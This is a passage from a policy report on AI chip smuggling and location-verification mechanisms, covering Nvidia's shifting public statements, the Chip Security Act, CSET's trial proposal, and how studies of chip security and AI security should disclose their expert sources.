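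On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In his written statement, he described Fleet Intelligence as a tool "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", the use Nvidia had declined to discuss in October.

Senator Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public. Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed that Megaspeed, a large customer based in Singapore, was not diverting chips to China. Megaspeed is under investigation and says reports about its business lack verifiable evidence.

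Mollman reports that Huang also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections of its data centres. He told the committee that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of the boxes there. Nvidia had cut off a major customer over such concerns five months before Huang repeated his denial to Bloomberg in November 2025, so "no evidence" was a poor summary of what Nvidia had seen by then. Megaspeed's reluctance doesn't prove diversion, though, and Huang may sincerely have thought there was an innocent explanation.

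The next day, International Business Times UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'* (2026) reported Warren's view that the reversal could expose Huang to export, fraud and securities charges. Given that risk, Nvidia's lawyers will probably examine any future statement about smuggling closely, and researchers can expect even more careful wording.

### Do the statements conflict?

Most of the apparent contradictions disappear once each statement is matched to the question it answered.

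| Date | Who spoke | Form | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Huang, to Bloomberg | Interview | Is smuggling happening? |
| July 2025 | Seven trade associations, to a House committee | Signed letter | Has anyone tested tracking at scale? |
| August 2025 | Nvidia, to the public in English and Chinese | Blog post | Do the chips contain hidden controls? |
| December 2025 | Nvidia, to customers and Reuters | Blog post, official statement and unnamed official | Can Nvidia monitor and locate a willing customer's chips? |
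| March 2026 | SIA, to the public | Written statement | Could companies meet the bill's mandates? |
| Before 12 November 2026 | Nvidia representatives, to Foster | Private talks, reported by Foster | Could Nvidia do what the bill asks? |
| 30 November 2026 | Nvidia, to the public | Announcement | Which customers must use the software? |
| 3 December 2026 | Huang, to a Senate committee | Sworn testimony | Is smuggling happening? |

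Three claims about tracking are easy to confuse. The first is that Nvidia can locate a chip if its owner cooperates. Nvidia offers this feature in its own software, and neither the SIA's statement nor the associations' letter contradicts the claim.

The second claim is that a location check would withstand a smuggler who tries to fake or avoid it. Nvidia has not claimed this publicly. Huang's "help detect and prevent" comes closest, but software can help catch careless smugglers and still fail against skilled ones. In July 2025, the associations complained that nobody had tested the technology against attackers. This is still a fair objection to the case for a mandate, since Nvidia hasn't published any such test of Fleet Intelligence.

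The third is that companies could meet a legal deadline. The SIA's doubts may have been about this, or about chipmakers whose products have fewer security features than Nvidia's. Foster didn't mention a deadline. An Nvidia engineer could tell him "of course we can do this" and still agree with the SIA that 180 days was too short.

So the SIA and Nvidia may not have disagreed. The association can still be criticised for not mentioning that one of its members had announced location software three months earlier. A legislator who read only the phrase "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" would not have guessed this.

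The August post and Fleet Intelligence are also compatible, because Nvidia had always made an exception for optional software. The rule of 30 November is harder to fit within that exception. A neocloud that must install the software to do business with Nvidia has less control than the post implied, even though the chip's hardware has not changed.

Nvidia changed its position on two points. It first said there was "no evidence" of smuggling, then spoke of "insignificant diversion," and then admitted under oath that smuggling happens. It also made a tool compulsory for some customers as an anti-smuggling measure, after officially describing it as a way to monitor health and inventory. Nvidia's earlier claim that it couldn't track chips after sale is harder to classify. It may have been an honest statement that stopped being true when the engineers finished the software.

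### What a study could have concluded at the time

In May 2025, location checks looked technically plausible, because independent experts told Reuters they were and Google reportedly tracked its own chips. It was unknown whether Nvidia's installed chips could support them. Huang denied that chips were being smuggled, but the charges in Singapore were a reason not to dismiss the problem.

By September the author could have added that industry wanted more testing and that Nvidia opposed hardware controls. But the author could not have accurately written that Nvidia says tracking is impossible, because the company's August post had not ruled out tracking by software.

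The December announcement justified a much firmer finding, that Nvidia could estimate which country a cooperating customer's Blackwell chip was in. It was still unknown how well this would work against smugglers and how long it would take to support older chips. The SIA's March 2026 statement didn't change these conclusions, because it included no test result or technical explanation. A good study would have quoted the statement as the SIA's position and asked the SIA which requirement it meant.

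Foster's account in November was worth a sentence in the text that also gave his role and noted the lack of written confirmation. The account made it somewhat more likely that Nvidia could comply with some version of the bill, but it fell well short of supporting a headline such as "Nvidia admits chip tracking works."

A study finished on 5 December 2026 could state as fact that Nvidia offers location software and has announced that some foreign customers must use it, and could cite Huang's testimony that smuggling occurs. It could not yet report how often the software places a chip in the wrong country, how many smuggled chips have been found with it, or whether Nvidia could extend it to every exported chip within 180 days.

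## Getting manufacturers to disclose facts that can be checked

Nvidia may already know how often Fleet Intelligence places a chip in the wrong country. But readers would have to trust any figure it published unless an outsider had watched the test or could repeat it. The table lists the main ways to make a company's private claim checkable, roughly from weakest to strongest. A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents.

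| Route | Who can use it | What it reveals | What stays secret | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers to specific questions | Anyone | A statement that others can quote and test | Whatever the company leaves out | The company answers vaguely or not at all |
| Review of a draft | Anyone with a draft | Errors the company wants corrected | Errors that suit the company | Readers mistake the review for approval |
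| Access under a confidentiality agreement | A researcher the company trusts | Design documents, to that researcher | The documents, and sometimes the findings | The company picks the documents or blocks publication |
| Neutral expert panel | A legislature or agency, or a company that agrees to one | A reasoned verdict | Most of the evidence behind it | The panel never sees the key documents |
| Confidential filing | A regulator with legal authority | Detailed data, to the regulator | Nearly everything, from the public | Nobody has time to check it |
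| Sworn testimony | Legislative committees, courts and some agencies | Answers that carry penalties if false | Anything nobody asks about | The witness doesn't know, or answers narrowly |
| Subpoena | Legislative committees, courts and some agencies | Existing documents | Trade secrets, if a court or agency protects them | The company fights it, or no document exists |
| Supervised test | Anyone with chips and a laboratory, ideally with the maker's help | A measurement that others can repeat | The design | The company prepares special samples |

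The order is rough because the value of an answer also depends on who gives it. An engineer's letter about signing times is better evidence than a chief executive's sworn answer if the chief executive has never seen the measurements. Legislators can address this by sending written questions after a hearing, since engineers can help answer them. A deliberately false reply can be a crime even if it wasn't made under oath.

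Subpoenas work best on documents that predate the dispute, because nobody wrote those to influence a bill. An old test report on Hopper's key protection, if one exists, would be better evidence than letters from Nvidia's lawyers.

BIS can already send companies compulsory surveys under the Defense Production Act, which generally keeps the answers confidential. Checking the answers is harder. Transformer describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained", and a regulator that tests none of the filings it collects can't tell whether they are accurate.

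A supervised test depends least on the manufacturer's honesty, provided the laboratory picks chips at random from ordinary stock, publishes its plan beforehand and reports every trial. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found much higher emissions when they measured the cars on the road. For the same reason, a test of location checks should include chips in working data centres, without the manufacturer knowing which ones.

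### What researchers can do without legal powers

Researchers can't compel manufacturers to answer, but they can ask questions that are easy to answer. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia's announcement of 30 November gave no start date for the new rule, no list of chip models and no total number of installed chips, and didn't explain what would happen to operators that refused. None of these facts would help a thief, so a researcher could ask for each in a separate question. Asking "What share of your data-centre chips run Fleet Intelligence?" is better than asking "How effective is Fleet Intelligence?", which Nvidia could answer without giving any facts that can be checked.

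A researcher who asks a manufacturer to review a draft should send only the factual passages and ask for a document or test to support each correction. The manufacturer will probably point out errors that hurt its case and may overlook those that help it. A start-up that sells location checks has the opposite incentive, so sending the same passages to both companies should catch more errors than sending them to either one alone.

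Before signing a confidentiality agreement, a researcher should get the right to publish a conclusion in a form agreed in advance. For example, the two sides could agree that the study will state whether the key protection would resist an attacker with $1 million and six months, whatever the answer. If the company can veto the conclusion after seeing it, readers will see only favourable ones. It also helps if only one team member signs, because the others can then keep publishing what they learn from public sources without disputes over where they learned it.

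Another option is to publish a precise assumption and invite corrections:

*We assume that an H100 can sign a landmark's challenge within 1 ms. If the true time is more than twice that, please tell us by 1 March and suggest how we could check it. We will publish any correction that we can confirm.*

Researchers should state their assumptions precisely, because an engineer can correct "within 1 ms" but not "quickly". Stating them also invites corrections from former employees, rivals and anyone with a rented chip. Researchers should break an assumption into parts where possible. A firmware engineer could correct a list of tasks, with the weeks each would take, much more easily than IAPS's 2024 estimate of under $1 million for a whole system.

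If nobody replies, the assumption is only slightly more likely to be true. The email may never have reached an engineer, the company's lawyers may forbid comment, or the company may worry that correcting one number would seem to endorse the rest. Suppose an analyst is 50% sure of an assumption, and the company would stay silent 98% of the time if it were true. Silence raises the analyst's confidence to 51% if the company would correct a false assumption 5% of the time, and to 62% if it would correct one 40% of the time.

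The second case is more realistic when the error hurts the company. A chip maker that opposes a mandate has a reason to object if a study assumes that signing is faster than it is, but no reason to object if the study assumes it is slower. Researchers will therefore learn more from the company's silence if they publish the estimate within their honest range that makes tracking look easiest.

Researchers can also suggest questions to a legislator's staff before a hearing, or request government records under freedom-of-information law, although agencies may withhold trade secrets.

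### CSET's case for a trial

Some facts are unavailable because nobody has collected them, and only a trial can supply them. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, recommends a trial. It compares physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation (including satellite positioning and pings) on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, co-author Jacob Feldgoise told a colleague, Tavenner, that only physical inspections and pings met all four. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

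CSET prefers a centralised ping system, with physical inspections to follow up the leads it produces. Voltgrid News, relaying another outlet's account, reports that CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Reaching that accuracy requires signing time to vary by no more than about 0.3 ms. Pings this accurate can easily distinguish a chip in Japan from one in China, but they can't tell neighbouring data centres apart. Pings also can't show who is using a chip.

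The cost comparison uses more than 10 million simulated scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find for the money. Physical inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is a strong result, but every scenario depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so the scenarios are not equivalent to independent observations.

Suppose a ping system costs $10 million a year and finds 500 diverted chips, while inspections cost $5 million and find 100. Pings then find 50 chips per million dollars and inspections find 20. If smugglers learned to fake more than 60% of the replies that would have exposed them, pings would find fewer than 200 chips, and inspections would find more per dollar. Before relying on CSET's ranking, a reader should therefore first check how much successful faking the scenarios allowed for.

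The total amount of smuggling is also unknown. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it matters a lot whether 50% or 90% of it is hidden. The true total would be twice what investigators have found if 50% is hidden, and ten times if 90% is. This difference would change how useful either method is, but probably not which is better.

CSET recommends that BIS first let each responsible company choose its own method. After a testing period, BIS could mandate whichever method worked best or keep letting companies choose. Feldgoise specified that any chosen method should meet all four criteria.

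A trial like this could measure things that no interviewee knows. If one correctly placed chip in 1,000 failed a check on an ordinary day, an engineer who had tried the system on 100 chips might never have seen a failure. A trial on 100,000 chips would record about 100 failures a day, and the operators could log what caused each one and how long it took to resolve. BIS could also compare methods that no single engineer has used side by side.

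A trial in which everyone cooperates shows little about how well the checks would catch smugglers, so BIS should include some deception in the trial. It could have 50 chips moved without telling the people running the checks, or pay security testers to fake replies. If the checks caught 45 of the 50 moves, the true detection rate for moves of that kind would probably be between 78% and 97%.

Companies could also skew the findings. A company that opposes a mandate could test a poorly designed system and report that it failed, while a vendor could leave out unfavorable results. BIS could make this harder by defining the measurements in advance and collecting the raw logs.

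#### Who should run the servers

To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET wants a BIS-certified third party to operate both the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports. Nvidia's software relies on Nvidia's own servers, as The Decoder notes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents company control as an advantage of the Chip Security Act, because companies would run the whole process and notify the government only after confirming a diversion.

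That arrangement relies on a company to report facts that could cost it money. If Nvidia found 3,000 of a customer's chips in China, it could lose the customer and face questions about what it knew. It might therefore wait for more evidence, or set the system to flag only the clearest cases. A third party would have no sale to lose, and researchers could compare its figures with the company's.

A third party would still rely on Nvidia's certificates to know that a reply came from a genuine chip. The third party's records would also show where a large share of the world's AI chips are, making it an obvious target for spies. The government would have to create a way to certify the third party, and Avellar and Grunewald note that no system yet exists for accrediting even the outside auditors who could inspect chips for BIS.

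### What the Chip Security Act would require

The first version of the Act would have imposed location checks within 180 days. The U.S. House text gave the Commerce Department a year to assess what other mechanisms to add. The latest detailed text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), puts an assessment first. Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered it in June to what appears to be the annual defence bill.

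Under this text, Commerce would begin its assessment the day the Act became law. It would have to identify mechanisms that could reliably show whether a chip had been illegally diverted or accessed, analyse what they would cost and develop incentives for industry to adopt them. It would then recommend a set of mechanisms that were effective, technically feasible and cost-effective, and preserved American technology leadership.

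Commerce would have to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, as well as the public. It would also have to seek input from companies in the chip supply chain, universities and other research organisations, and experts in fields such as firmware, hardware security, privacy and export compliance.

Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 and issue a final rule within a year. That leaves 60 days between the report and the proposed rules, so any trial meant to inform the rules would have to start almost at once. However, Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, which would allow something like CSET's flexible period after the rule takes effect. The text doesn't direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so the two to three years that CSIS cites for major chip changes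 matter much less to this version.

Huizenga's text also requires a second, more thorough assessment within two years, repeated annually for three years. Commerce would examine ways to prevent tampering, whether they slowed the chips or created new weaknesses, and how much it would cost to defeat them at scale. A legislator would want that cost estimate before voting for a mandate, but it might arrive a year after the final rule.

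Under the assessment clauses, Commerce would have to ask companies for their views, but a company could send a vague reply. The clauses don't require anyone to test a mechanism, and they don't create an independent panel. Elsewhere, the text lets Commerce require chip designers to supply information for a record of where exported chips are and who uses them, including "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms". Lawyers would need to determine whether that covers a test report on key storage.

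#### The bill's status

The Act was not law as of 4 December 2026. In March, a House committee voted 42–0 to send an amended version to the full House, according to the online summary *HR-3447-119* and BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version. In November, Newsroom America described the Act as one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might add to that version.

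Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott publicly supported a group of chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his approval was the last one needed to add three export-control bills to the defence package. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, but congressional leaders had not yet released the package, and its version of the Act may be worded differently from Huizenga's.

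### The car-emissions dispute

Congress gave a regulator much stronger tools in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970. The law required carmakers to cut two pollutants, carbon monoxide and unburned fuel, by 90% by the 1975 model year. Carmakers said they didn't have the technology. They could get a one-year delay, but only if they showed that they had tried in good faith and that no effective technology was available.

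Congress also had the EPA commission a feasibility study from the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. The EPA had to give the Academy any information it requested, and could use its legal powers to get that information from carmakers and order them to run tests. Carmakers could ask the EPA to keep trade secrets confidential, but not emissions data.

In January 1972, the Academy's committee reported that the technology was not yet available, but that the larger carmakers might be able to meet the 1975 standards under certain conditions. Drivers would have to be able to replace worn-out catalysts, regulators would have to average the emissions of production cars, and filling stations would have to sell fuel with very little of the lead and other substances that ruin catalysts. This was much more useful than a plain yes or no, because the government could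 act on the conditions. The EPA later required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974.

The EPA refused the delay in May 1972. It had test results for several hundred cars from carmakers and developers of emission controls, but only one car had met the standards after the required 50,000 miles. The agency therefore adjusted the other results to predict how 1975 cars would perform. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court found that the EPA had not shown that this method was reliable enough, and sent the decision back. The agency then granted the year's delay but set interim limits, which were stricter in California.

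Most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Carmakers did not have to meet the original limit for unburned fuel until 1980, or the one for carbon monoxide until 1981. So the carmakers were partly right that the deadline was infeasible, but their claim was a poor predictor of whether the main technology would work.

In December 1972, the EPA tested small Honda cars with a new type of engine at its own laboratory, and they met the 1975 standards without a catalytic converter. The result disproved the claim that no car could comply, although it didn't prove that Detroit could do the same with large cars.

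Congress could copy several of these provisions for chips by naming an outside body to judge feasibility, letting that body see confidential data through a regulator, and having the regulator order tests. The courts would be a weaker check than they were in 1973, because the export-control law that Huizenga's text relies on exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review. The tests would need to cover attacks by smugglers as well as normal use.

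### What disclosure costs

Secrets can leak from any panel or regulator, and a chip maker can't take back a design that a rival has seen. A panel can reduce the risk by reading documents on the company's premises, taking no copies and asking only for what it needs. For example, it doesn't need the chip's full design to judge whether Hopper can sign a landmark's challenge.

Disclosure can also help attackers. A panel that found a way to extract a chip's key should tell the manufacturer first and publish only what kind of attacker could do it. Huizenga's text would let Commerce put sensitive findings in a classified annex to its public report. Some of the danger comes from the mechanisms themselves, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues. This risk is a good reason to have outsiders test a mechanism before it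 is used in a million chips.

These procedures are slow. The Academy's committee reported about a year after Congress passed the 1970 law, and a court was still reviewing the EPA's decision a year after that. Nvidia releases new chips so often that a similar panel could finish its work on one just as customers moved on to the next. Measuring a rented H100's signing time might take a few days, so a panel should spend its time on questions that need confidential documents.

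The panel may also come to depend on the company it is judging. Few people understand how data-centre chips store their keys, and many of those who do have worked for a chip maker or hope to. The panel needs the company's goodwill to get documents without a legal fight, which may make its members reluctant to write a harsh report. It helps to pay the members from public funds and keep the company out of their selection. The panel should also publish a list of everything it asked for and did not receive.

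## Judging a published study by what it discloses

Readers can't sit in on a study's interviews, so they have to judge the evidence by what the authors disclose. Nine questions cover most of what they need to know:

1. How many experts did the authors consult, and how many refused?
2. What kinds of expert were they?
3. How did the authors choose them?
4. What did the authors ask?
5. On what terms did the experts speak?
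6. Which conclusions depend on their answers?
7. Who disagreed, and about what?
8. Who stood to gain or lose, including the authors and funders?
9. What evidence from outside the interviews supports each claim?

A study that leaves most of these questions unanswered may still be right, but readers have less reason to believe it. The sixth question can save them a lot of work. If a report on chip tracking takes its server costs from public price lists and its firmware schedule from one engineer, readers need to ask about experts only when judging the schedule.

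### Reporting standards

Health researchers often use COREQ, a checklist for reporting interviews that Allison Tong, Peter Sainsbury and Jonathan Craig published in 2007. Its 32 items cover the research team, the study's design and the analysis. Some, such as which software the researchers used to sort their notes, hardly matter for a study of chips.

Some omissions matter a great deal, such as leaving out how many people refused to be interviewed. Under the COREQ checklist, researchers report this number and the reasons for refusal. Suppose an analyst invites 20 chip engineers and ten academics, and two engineers and nine academics accept. "We interviewed 11 experts" would be true but would hide that 90% of the engineers refused.

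Researchers also report their own assumptions and interests, and whether anyone else, such as a press officer, sat in on the interviews. They publish their questions so readers can spot leading ones. They label quotations with participant numbers so readers can tell whether six striking remarks came from six people or one. They describe views that only a few people held, because in a security study a lone dissenter may be the only person who knows about a flaw.

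The best-known principles for numerical judgements are those behind Cooke's classical model. One is accountability, which means that other researchers can examine the data and reproduce the result. Another is empirical control, which means testing experts' judgements against known answers, for example with seed questions. By convention, studies that use the model publish the experts' names and qualifications but don't reveal who gave which estimate.

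To meet the accountability principle, a chip study would have to publish the exact wording of each question, every expert's estimate and the rule for combining the estimates. It would also have to mention any experts whose answers it left out, as Murray, Papadatos and colleagues did in their cybercrime pilot.

### Three RAND studies of AI security

RAND has based three studies of AI security partly on expert interviews. The best known, published in 2024, is about how to protect model weights. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) is about how to get AI companies to adopt stronger security. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers how companies could protect the techniques that make their models better or cheaper.

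| Question | RAND (2024) | Mitch and colleagues (2025) | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many experts? | 32 | 17 interviews | 20 workshop participants, half of them in person; eight interviews |
| How many refused? | Not stated | Some federal experts, number not stated | Not stated |
| What kinds? | Six job types, with numbers | Government, AI industry and cybersecurity, without numbers | Nine areas of expertise, with numbers |
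| Chosen how? | Not stated | Not stated | For relevant backgrounds, with no further detail |
| Asked what? | Questions in an appendix | Questions in an appendix | Main workshop questions in the text |
| On what terms? | Experts could choose to be named | No names; terms not stated in the methods chapter | Chatham House Rule |
| Which conclusions depend on them? | Mainly the security levels and recommendations | Mainly the ideas for cooperation between government and industry | The attack ratings and security levels |
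| Who disagreed? | Topics, but not who took which side | Not stated in the methods chapter | Topics, and sometimes the background of each side |
| Whose interests can readers see? | Job types; money from unnamed RAND supporters | Sectors; money from Open Philanthropy and others | Expertise but not employers; donors listed online |
| What outside evidence? | Real attacks and published literature | Existing security rules in other industries | Published literature and past thefts |

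None of the three studies fully explains how it found its experts, so readers can't tell whether most of them came through one person's contacts.

Mitch and colleagues disclose gaps in their sample. They approached several dozen federal experts in early 2025, just as a new president was taking office, and some were reluctant to talk. The study included only 17 interviews across all three sectors, so many of those experts can't have taken part. The researchers also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies, so their findings about which security measures companies find hardest may depend on a handful of insiders.

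Their case studies are easier to check because they concern published rules for industries such as nuclear power and health care. The text refers to seven sets of rules, but one table lists eight, and a later comparison leaves out FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services. The error doesn't affect the argument much, and readers can find it only because the authors listed their cases.

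Brass-Gershovich and colleagues disclose the most about their panel. Only one of the 20 participants is listed under AI research, compared with three under attacks that use human spies. The panel was therefore well suited to judging how secrets leak, but less suited to judging how much strict security would slow research, which was one of the most controversial subjects in the study. The report also links some disagreements to participants' careers. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought the rooms were essential for defending against states.

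The report is less clear about its ratings of attacks. According to one chapter, experts chose between two answers, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. According to the next, experts rated each attack from 1 to 5. If ten of 20 experts call an attack feasible and ten call it infeasible, a simple conversion gives a score of 3, the same as if all 20 thought the attack moderately feasible. Readers would need the individual answers to tell these cases apart. The text refers them to Appendix D for the full scores, but the contents page gives that appendix a different subject and lists no table of scores.

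### Three papers on chip mechanisms

*Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) proposed building security functions into AI chips so that regulators could enforce export rules. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) outlined a design called FlexHEG, in which an AI chip and a secure processor that supervises it share a tamper-proof case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they were to use. The CNAS column below covers the summary on CNAS's website, which is all that many readers will look at.

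| Question | CNAS (2024), web summary | Petrie and colleagues (2024) | Ansari (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many experts? | Not stated | Nine people thanked | None in the method |
| How many refused? | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable |
| What kinds? | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable |
| Chosen how? | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable |
| Asked what? | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable |
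| On what terms? | Not stated | Named, but terms not stated | Not applicable |
| Which conclusions depend on them? | Not stated | Not stated | None; the ratings depend on published work |
| Who disagreed? | Not stated | Not stated | Where sources differed, the paper uses the more cautious rating |
| Whose interests can readers see? | Not stated | Employers of three of the four authors | The author's university |
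| What outside evidence? | Security features in existing chips | Published designs and calculations | Published literature |

A paper can be useful without interviews. Ansari reviewed literature that anyone can look up, so "not applicable" is not a criticism of the paper. The weakness of a literature review is that it repeats its sources' guesses along with their facts.

Petrie and colleagues similarly make some claims that need no expert. For example, anyone with a physics textbook can check their calculation that a chip producing 700 watts of heat would run about 42°C hotter than the outside of a copper case two centimetres thick. Their judgement that such cases could be adapted to AI chips does need an expert. They thank nine people for "useful discussions and comments" but don't say whether any of them had designed such a case.

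Two of the four authors worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. ARIA later commissioned follow-up reports, including Aarne and Petrie's *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025). An agency that funds work on a design presumably hopes the design is feasible. Both reports disclose the connection to ARIA, so readers can allow for possible bias.

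### The people RAND consulted

Of the 32 people interviewed for the 2024 report, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Four were independent experts who had worked at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half of the interviewees were therefore well placed to know how frontier AI companies protect their models, because they had worked inside one. But the 14 current staff worked for firms that would have to pay for better protection.

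RAND thanks 18 experts by name, as well as others who preferred to stay anonymous. It added these acknowledgements when it revised the report in June 2024, but didn't list anyone's job or employer, so readers have to look those up. At the time, Jason Clinton ran security at Anthropic, Vijay Bolina at Google DeepMind and Phil Venables at Google Cloud. Anne Neuberger was a deputy national security adviser at the White House, and Chris Inglis had been the first US National Cyber Director. Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to the British government's AI safety team during the study, so readers can't tell which job she was drawing on even if they look her up.

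The list is good evidence that RAND could reach people who know the subject, but it is weak evidence for any particular claim, as are the professors' names in the IAPS brief. RAND warns that "not all consulted experts support all recommendations and conclusions" and that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of their employers. It would therefore be false to say that the White House and Anthropic back RAND's security plan.

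Readers also can't tell from the names what each person discussed. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the 38 attacks that RAND scored. If each of the 32 experts had commented on ten, the average attack would have received only about eight opinions.

The people named may not represent the whole group either. At least 14 of the 32 interviewees aren't on the list, and a company's head of security can accept public thanks more easily than a serving intelligence officer. The breakdown by job type is better evidence about the panel because it covers every interviewee.

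A few of the most alarming entries in RAND's report rest on anonymous testimony. For a small number of advanced attacks, RAND accepted several experts' statements that states had carried them out, although no public evidence existed. Two officials who had read the same classified document would have counted as two experts. Where RAND had no direct evidence to offer, it cited similar public cases, which make the attack more plausible but don't prove that it has happened.

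The authors have interests too. One of the six, Dan Lahav, worked for Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and such companies gain when AI developers spend more on security. The report names his employer in a footnote.

### Tracing a claim to its source

Ansari warns that time is running out to build controls into AI chips. According to the paper, the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. That is roughly as long as a few countries are likely to dominate chip manufacturing, which makes such controls practical. Ansari describes this warning as perhaps the paper's most distinctive contribution, so it matters where the estimate of 18 months to four years comes from.

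The paper cites the 2024 CNAS report for the figure. IAPS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, a web page about that report, names its authors as Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. In its summary, CNAS says that firms could achieve adequate hardware security with "as little as 18 months of involved technical effort", or up to four years. The summary introduces the figure with "This report estimates" and mentions no test, document or expert, so it gives no basis for the figure beyond the authors' own judgement. Anyone who wants to rely on the figure should look for the reasoning in the full report, and ask the authors if it isn't there.

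The scope of the claim also changed. CNAS was estimating how long it would take to make tampering with a chip detectable or impossible, and it expected much of the rest to be a moderate extension of existing features. Ansari applies the range to three kinds of mechanism, including cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. Such proof is largely a different research problem, and there is no obvious reason it should take the same time.

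The wording also became firmer. CNAS's summary described what leading firms "could" achieve, but Ansari's description of one mechanism states what full implementation "would require". The introduction calls the range the mechanisms' "development timelines" without noting that it is an estimate. It also omits CNAS's condition that leading firms put in the effort, although the 18 months can't begin until they do.

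Others have built on both papers. A blog post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, refers to "the CNAS forecast" and suggests subtracting about a year from the time needed for an ideal solution. Its author admits to being quite uncertain, while others usually treat the figure with less caution. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses Ansari's readiness scale to assess 20 ways of governing AI models in use, and matches 12 of them to Ansari's hardware mechanisms. If one of Ansari's ratings is wrong, the error could also affect the comparisons in *Beyond Training*.

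Petrie and colleagues offer little independent support. They list manufacturing at scale within two to four years as a requirement that a good design should meet, not as a forecast, and Aarne co-wrote both reports. CSIS's figure of two to three years for major changes to chip design and manufacture is better support. It makes "several years" a reasonable summary, but it doesn't justify treating 18 months as a firm minimum.

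#### A figure from a chatbot

Another claim has a source that readers can identify exactly. Petrie and colleagues estimate that encrypting all the traffic between H100s would take about 3% of each chip's computing power. A footnote gives the calculation:

900 billion bytes a second × 60 operations per byte = 54 trillion operations a second

The H100 can perform 1,980 trillion operations a second, so the share is 2.7%. The footnote cites "Claude and wikipedia" for the 60 operations per byte. Claude is Anthropic's AI model.

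Few authors would admit to this, and the admission is useful because it shows readers which number to check. The other inputs are worth checking too. The figure of 1,980 trillion is the H100's speed at multiplying matrices, but encryption consists mostly of table look-ups and bitwise operations, which the chip's matrix units aren't built to do. Running the encryption as ordinary software could therefore take far more than 3% of the chip's capacity. Dedicated encryption circuits, which the report also discusses, would probably take much less.

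The footnote calls the result an "order-of-magnitude estimate", so 1% or 10% would also be consistent with it. In the table where the authors assess whether their design would slow the chip, the overhead is "roughly 3%", without that caution. A later author who copied the figure from the table would not know that it originally came from a chatbot.

### Reporting a claim that nobody can check

Sometimes a study needs a claim that it can't verify. In this invented example, an engineer at a chip maker has given an estimate of how long a firmware update would take. A poor report of it would be:

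*Industry experts say that adding location checks to existing AI chips would take at least 18 months.*

A better one would be:

*One firmware engineer told us in October 2026 that adding location checks to AI chips already in data centres would take about 18 months with normal staffing. The engineer works for a chip maker that opposes a tracking mandate, and spoke on condition that we name neither of them. About ten of the 18 months were for testing on different server models. We found no document that confirms or contradicts this. We separately asked two engineers at other chip makers, who estimated six and nine months, but neither had tested firmware on as many server models. We therefore use a range of six to 18 months, and can't say whether a one-year deadline is realistic. A public record of how long a similar update took would help to settle the question.*

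The poor version attributes one engineer's estimate to several experts and changes "about 18 months" to "at least 18 months". It also leaves out the employer's interest, the staffing assumption and the two lower estimates. A legislator who read it would probably conclude that a one-year deadline was impossible.

The better version is at least six times as long, so a study can't treat every remark this way. It should do so for any claim that would change a conclusion if false. For less important claims, a clause is enough, such as "according to one engineer at a company that opposes the mandate".

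### Disclosure without names

Researchers may object that so much disclosure would drive their sources away. This concern is reasonable, because if they required sources to be named, mainly people with their employers' approval would agree to talk.

However, most of the nine questions are about what the researchers did, and researchers can answer them without identifying anyone. They can publish their interview questions, the dates of the interviews, how they found participants and how many people from each sector refused. They can say that three of five firmware engineers supported a claim and that two of those three worked for companies that opposed a mandate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked under the Chatham House Rule, removed names before the analysis and deleted their recordings after checking the transcripts. They still published how many participants had each kind of expertise.

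Anonymity also doesn't guarantee that people will talk. Mitch and colleagues named none of their interviewees, yet federal experts hesitated to speak with them because of the change of president.

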